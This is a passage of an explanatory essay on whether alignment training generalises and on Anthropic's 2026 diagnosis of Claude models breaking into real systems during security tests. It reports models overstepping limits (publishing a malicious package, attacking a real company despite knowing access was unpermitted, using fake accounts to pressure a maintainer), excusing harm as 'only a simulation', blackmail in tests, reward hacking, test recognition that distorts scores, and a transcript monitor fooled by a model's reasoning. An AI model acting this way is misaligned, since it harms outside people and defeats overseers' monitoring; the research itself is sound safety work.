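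The same thing happened in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic trained it on situations like the tests, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not receive this training. Sonnet 4.5 also recognised Anthropic's tests as tests, which is another reason to distrust its good scores.

The effect of the advice data depended heavily on its quality. In the last step of preparing it, Claude rewrote each answer to match its *constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 per cent, almost as high as with no extra training.

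Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well. In one experiment this lowered the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, and the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. But the models had not fully adopted Claude's character, since they gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think.

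Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, tested the role of reasons more directly. They first trained two copies of a small model on documents that gave different reasons for the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy's documents explained the preferences by a liking for affordable things, and the other's by a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on the same examples of those preferences. The first copy came to prefer cheaper art and transport, and the second took more pro-American political positions, so the examples alone didn't determine what the model learned.

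They then used the method on a test much like Anthropic's, in which an AI agent learns it may be replaced. Explanatory documents followed by examples of good behaviour lowered the rate of harmful actions from 68 to 5 per cent in one model and from 54 to 7 per cent in another. Neither the documents nor the examples achieved this alone. But one of the models did about as well without the documents when it had enough examples that included written reasoning, so reasons may matter most when examples are scarce.

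These successes have not made alignment training dependable. Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey wrote in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues had themselves warned that a score of zero on their tests was no guarantee, and they didn't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

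A larger experiment suggests that repairs carry over better when they are developed against several tests. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had AI agents search for ways to correct ten known faults, including flattery, deception and giving in to attempts to get round a model's rules. The agents tried to improve a small model's scores on three to five tests for each fault, without seeing the questions. For all ten faults, the best method also improved the score on a further test that the agents didn't know about, and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents worked with only one test, the improvement did not generalise.

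That is encouraging for faults that researchers understand well enough to measure in several independent ways. But no test yet existed for what Betley and co-authors found when they asked their model trained on insecure code about other subjects.

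## Diagnosing Claude after its break-ins of 2026

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic set out to diagnose this fault, which nobody had planted, with several methods that researchers had tried on planted faults.

In each test, the model had to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompt said the model had no internet access but set no limits on where it could look. An outside company had built the test environments, and a misconfiguration left them connected to the internet. The tests measured what the models could do, so they ran without the filters that block hacking in Anthropic's released products.

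- Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model got into a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional target, which had nearly the same name. It did so in four separate runs, downloading user data and altering records.
- An internal research model attacked unrelated systems after its target shut down, and got into one. It stopped when it recognised a real company.
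- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried eight times to give up, but the command for doing so didn't work. It then entered an outsider's machine and read one person's personal information.

Anthropic started looking for such cases only after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models had escaped from a test environment. A search of about 141,000 test runs found three of the incidents but missed the January one involving Opus 4.6. A later search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

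### The first diagnosis and the second

Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The prompt had misled the models about internet access, and in their written reasoning the models mostly treated the systems they found as part of the exercise. Anthropic was also encouraged that the newest of the three models it examined, an internal research model, had stopped by itself.

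Six weeks later, Anthropic revised this diagnosis. It said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said about them. It now identified two faults. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. The other was recklessness, a willingness to pursue the task even if this could harm people. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to conceal what the models had done.

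The research model's restraint was also partly luck. When the researchers reran its transcript from the point where it had stopped, it stopped again within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of the reruns.

To test for bias, they showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence that the model had encountered during its run. The copies classified 79 per cent of the evidence as coming from real systems. During the incident, only 1 per cent of the model's actions were followed by output clearly stating this. Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence when it was shown separately, but mostly failed to do so during the task.

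The researchers also interrupted the recorded run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to its plan, it said they might in up to 88 per cent of answers. By the time it published the package, it almost never did. Anthropic found no attempt to hide the actions themselves, but the model was about twice as likely to admit possible harm if the question said that its operators wouldn't read the answer (27 per cent against 13).

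### What made the models stop

A model's answers about itself may be wrong or dishonest, so the researchers also edited the transcripts, let the models continue from there, and watched what they did:

| Model | Change to the transcript | What the model then did |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Evidence that the internet was real | Went ahead about as often as before |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the host was on the public internet | Never published the package by the original route |
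| Mythos 5 | A reminder of the task's limits just before it acted | Stopped in 90% of reruns |
| Mythos 5 | The same reminder three turns earlier | Stopped in 40% |
| Research model | Permission to end a broken task without penalty | Gave up in every rerun soon after its target failed |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was real | Still engaged with its site in 67%, compared with 69% before |
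| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | Engaged in 23%, almost always only to read |
| Opus 4.7 | A forceful note from the operator prohibiting access | Never engaged |

When researchers added evidence just as Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, the share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but its actions hardly changed. Opus 4.7, by contrast, had already identified the company as real but treated the exercise as authorisation for the attack. When the researchers asked who had authorised it, the model acknowledged every time that its actions were not permitted.

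The two models therefore need different repairs, although both attacked real systems. Teaching Opus 4.7 to recognise the real internet would have been useless, because it had already recognised it. The experiments showed this by changing one suspected cause at a time, which is the main reason to trust them more than the first diagnosis. Anthropic acknowledges that they still have a weakness, because the edited transcripts contain the model's earlier misbehaviour and the model may partly be continuing that behaviour.

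Interpretability added less evidence. In 44 of the 234 actions in which Mythos 5 called the environment simulated, natural language autoencoders, which turn a model's activations into sentences, gave some sign that it was real. Other descriptions included the phrase "building a justification for continuing". But the descriptions sometimes contain made-up details, and that phrase could simply describe a model writing an argument for continuing. Anthropic treats these results as weak evidence. It most trusts the model's written reasoning and answers to questions, because researchers have the most experience with them, although relying on the written reasoning had led to the first, mistaken diagnosis.

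### Rival explanations

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes the incidents as a problem in the supply chain for tests, rather than four separate model failures, because one partner had built all the environments. Anthropic agrees that proper isolation would have prevented them. The false statement about internet access and the matching company name probably misled the models too.

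However, a separate incident is hard to explain by a misconfigured environment at one supplier. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access in its own security tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. AISI (2026) describes the worst case, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Finding no concealment in the other four incidents doesn't mean that Mythos 5 never deceives people.

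A more charitable explanation is that the models had learned to expect simulations. Much of their training takes place in simulated environments, so an uncertain model that guesses "simulation" is usually right. In about 0.025 per cent of its training episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds that nothing was real. Most of these cases came from a group of computer tasks, some of which had no working solution. Such training could explain why the model started with the wrong belief, but not why strong evidence against that belief had so little effect on its actions.

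Anthropic suspects that training tasks which reward cheating contributed to the break-ins. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it describes deliberately training a Claude model on 80 environments that rewarded cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. In a simplified version of the OpenAI incident, it carried out the attack in 38 per cent of runs, while Anthropic's production models never did. Rewarding cheating in training can therefore produce this kind of behaviour, but the experiment doesn't show that it caused the break-ins. The rate of mild biased reasoning fell during Mythos 5's own training, and Anthropic found no single root cause.

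The most specific lead is Anthropic's choice between two versions of Mythos 5. It trained one on tasks with a legitimate obstacle, where it rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It left these tasks out of the other version's training, partly because it feared they made the model lazy. The version trained without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation. Staff found that version much more usable, and Anthropic chose it for release.

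Anthropic now considers this a mistake. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, the released model averages about 4.1, while a version trained from the same midpoint with more alignment tasks averages about 2.8. The missing tasks may not explain the whole difference, because Anthropic had also penalised the released version for asking unnecessary questions, which could discourage a model from checking whether something is allowed. The choice also doesn't explain why the other three models broke into real systems.

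### Repairs to the tests and to the models

Some of the repairs work whichever diagnosis is correct. Anthropic paused its security tests, moved the riskiest ones to stronger isolation, and built a classifier that blocks an attempted escape, ends the test and alerts a person. It asks partners to verify that a test environment is sealed and that the task can be solved. Partners should also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims that might be false.

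The new blocking monitors reliably catch the recorded behaviour. Another monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions because the monitor, itself a language model, accepted Mythos 5's written reasoning that everything was simulated. When the researchers removed that reasoning, it flagged about 50 per cent. A fault in a model's reasoning can therefore mislead a monitor that reads the reasoning.

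Anthropic is also fixing training environments that reward cheating and adding more tasks in which the right response is to stop. To test newer models, it built a simulated exercise that a model could solve only by going beyond its limits. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1.

This is a large improvement on Mythos 5, but not on every earlier model. Opus 4.6 scored 21 per cent and Opus 4.7 scored 22 per cent, lower than either of the newer models, although Opus 4.7 and an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into real systems. So a low score in this simulation does not prove that a model will behave safely outside it. The newer models did better on a different test, which measured how often they tried to escape from a restricted environment during ordinary programming work. Opus 5 tried in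 15 per cent of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none, while the older Opus models tried in 35 to 56 per cent.

Anthropic attributes the better scores to changes it made for other reasons, since it had not been tracking biased reasoning closely when it trained these models. The scores therefore also don't show that the diagnosis led to a cure. Some earlier alignment training did not carry over to unfamiliar situations, and it is still unknown whether repairs based on the diagnosis will.

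### Whether earlier assessments foresaw the failure

Anthropic says its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It had seen milder forms, as when Claude Fable 5 talked itself into price-fixing in a business simulation after calling the practice unethical. But no audit had included a security exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real and had no intended solution within its limits. Auditors can often find a planted fault by questioning a model, but this misalignment appeared in runs that lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

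Outside testing was no more likely to find the fault. METR (2026) evaluated Mythos 5 before its release, but measured what the model could do on 38 difficult software tasks. The developer's own tests were therefore the main chance to discover the fault in advance, and the harm occurred during some of those tests.

### Models that recognise tests

Anthropic has since added reconstructions of the incidents to its audits. These are informative only if a model behaves in them as it would in reality. Anthropic already had reason to doubt this in 2025, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised tests. Researchers compared the model's internal activity at different stages of training and found that representations of fake or suspicious content had grown stronger in tests for misalignment.

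When researchers suppressed these representations during the tests, misbehaviour increased in some cases, though it generally stayed at or below the level of earlier Claude models. So recognising the tests had made Sonnet 4.5 look somewhat better than it was, but this didn't account for all of the model's good behaviour. The check is useful but limited, because it covers only the representations researchers have found, and suppressing them may change other things too.

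Sonnet 4.5 behaved better when it took a situation for a test, but in the 2026 incidents Mythos 5 excused its attacks by calling the internet a simulation. In Anthropic's reconstructions, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. They might have stopped on the real internet, or they might have mistaken it for a simulation, as Mythos 5 did. When a model recognises a test, its score can therefore be either too good or too bad, and a developer can't correct the score without knowing which.

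XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. According to the article, they disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise they are being evaluated. In December 2026, AISI reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

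### METR's review of the case for low risk

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues more broadly that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. It adds that if misalignment appears only in certain situations, safeguards will probably prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that the risk was low. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the previous rating was "very low".

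METR published its review of this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training worked. They called Anthropic's document "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

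They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. They also thought, based on examples Anthropic had left out of the public version, that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A developer can't rely much on a reassuring result if its methods would give the same result at higher risk.

The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the document. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither. Its comments led to minor changes and didn't alter the conclusions. Anthropic had conceded part of the criticism in August, when it wrote in a list of limitations that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that misalignment confined to certain situations may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

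Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the field has no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that when a model scores well on an alignment test, it is hard to tell whether training only taught it to do well on the test.

Limited capability is a better-supported reason for reassurance, but it won't last if models keep improving. Mythos 5's limits were already hard to establish, since METR could not use its tasks to find the upper limit of the model's abilities. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low. It added that those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

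### What a developer could claim

On this evidence, a developer could reasonably claim that the models of July 2026 were unlikely to cause a catastrophe, mainly because they weren't capable enough. It could name two faults that contributed to the break-ins, list changes that stopped the attacks in reruns, and say that its new monitors catch the behaviour in the recorded incidents. All these claims are about particular models, tests or transcripts.

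The developer could not claim to know why Mythos 5 was so much worse than the other models, or whether its successors would behave well if they reached the real internet by mistake. It also could not claim that its next audit would reveal a different fault of the same severity, because previous audits had missed this one.

A guarantee would also cover situations that nobody has tested. The closest thing to one in these incidents was the isolation of the test environment. If a machine has no route to the internet, a model running on it can't break into outside systems, whatever it believes and however reckless it is. Anthropic relied on that valid argument, but the machines did have a route. Isolation can also fail if a model exploits an unknown flaw in a sealed environment, as OpenAI's models had done. Engineers can inspect a network's configuration and search its software for flaws before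 a test begins, but nobody yet has a comparable procedure for checking that a model isn't reckless.
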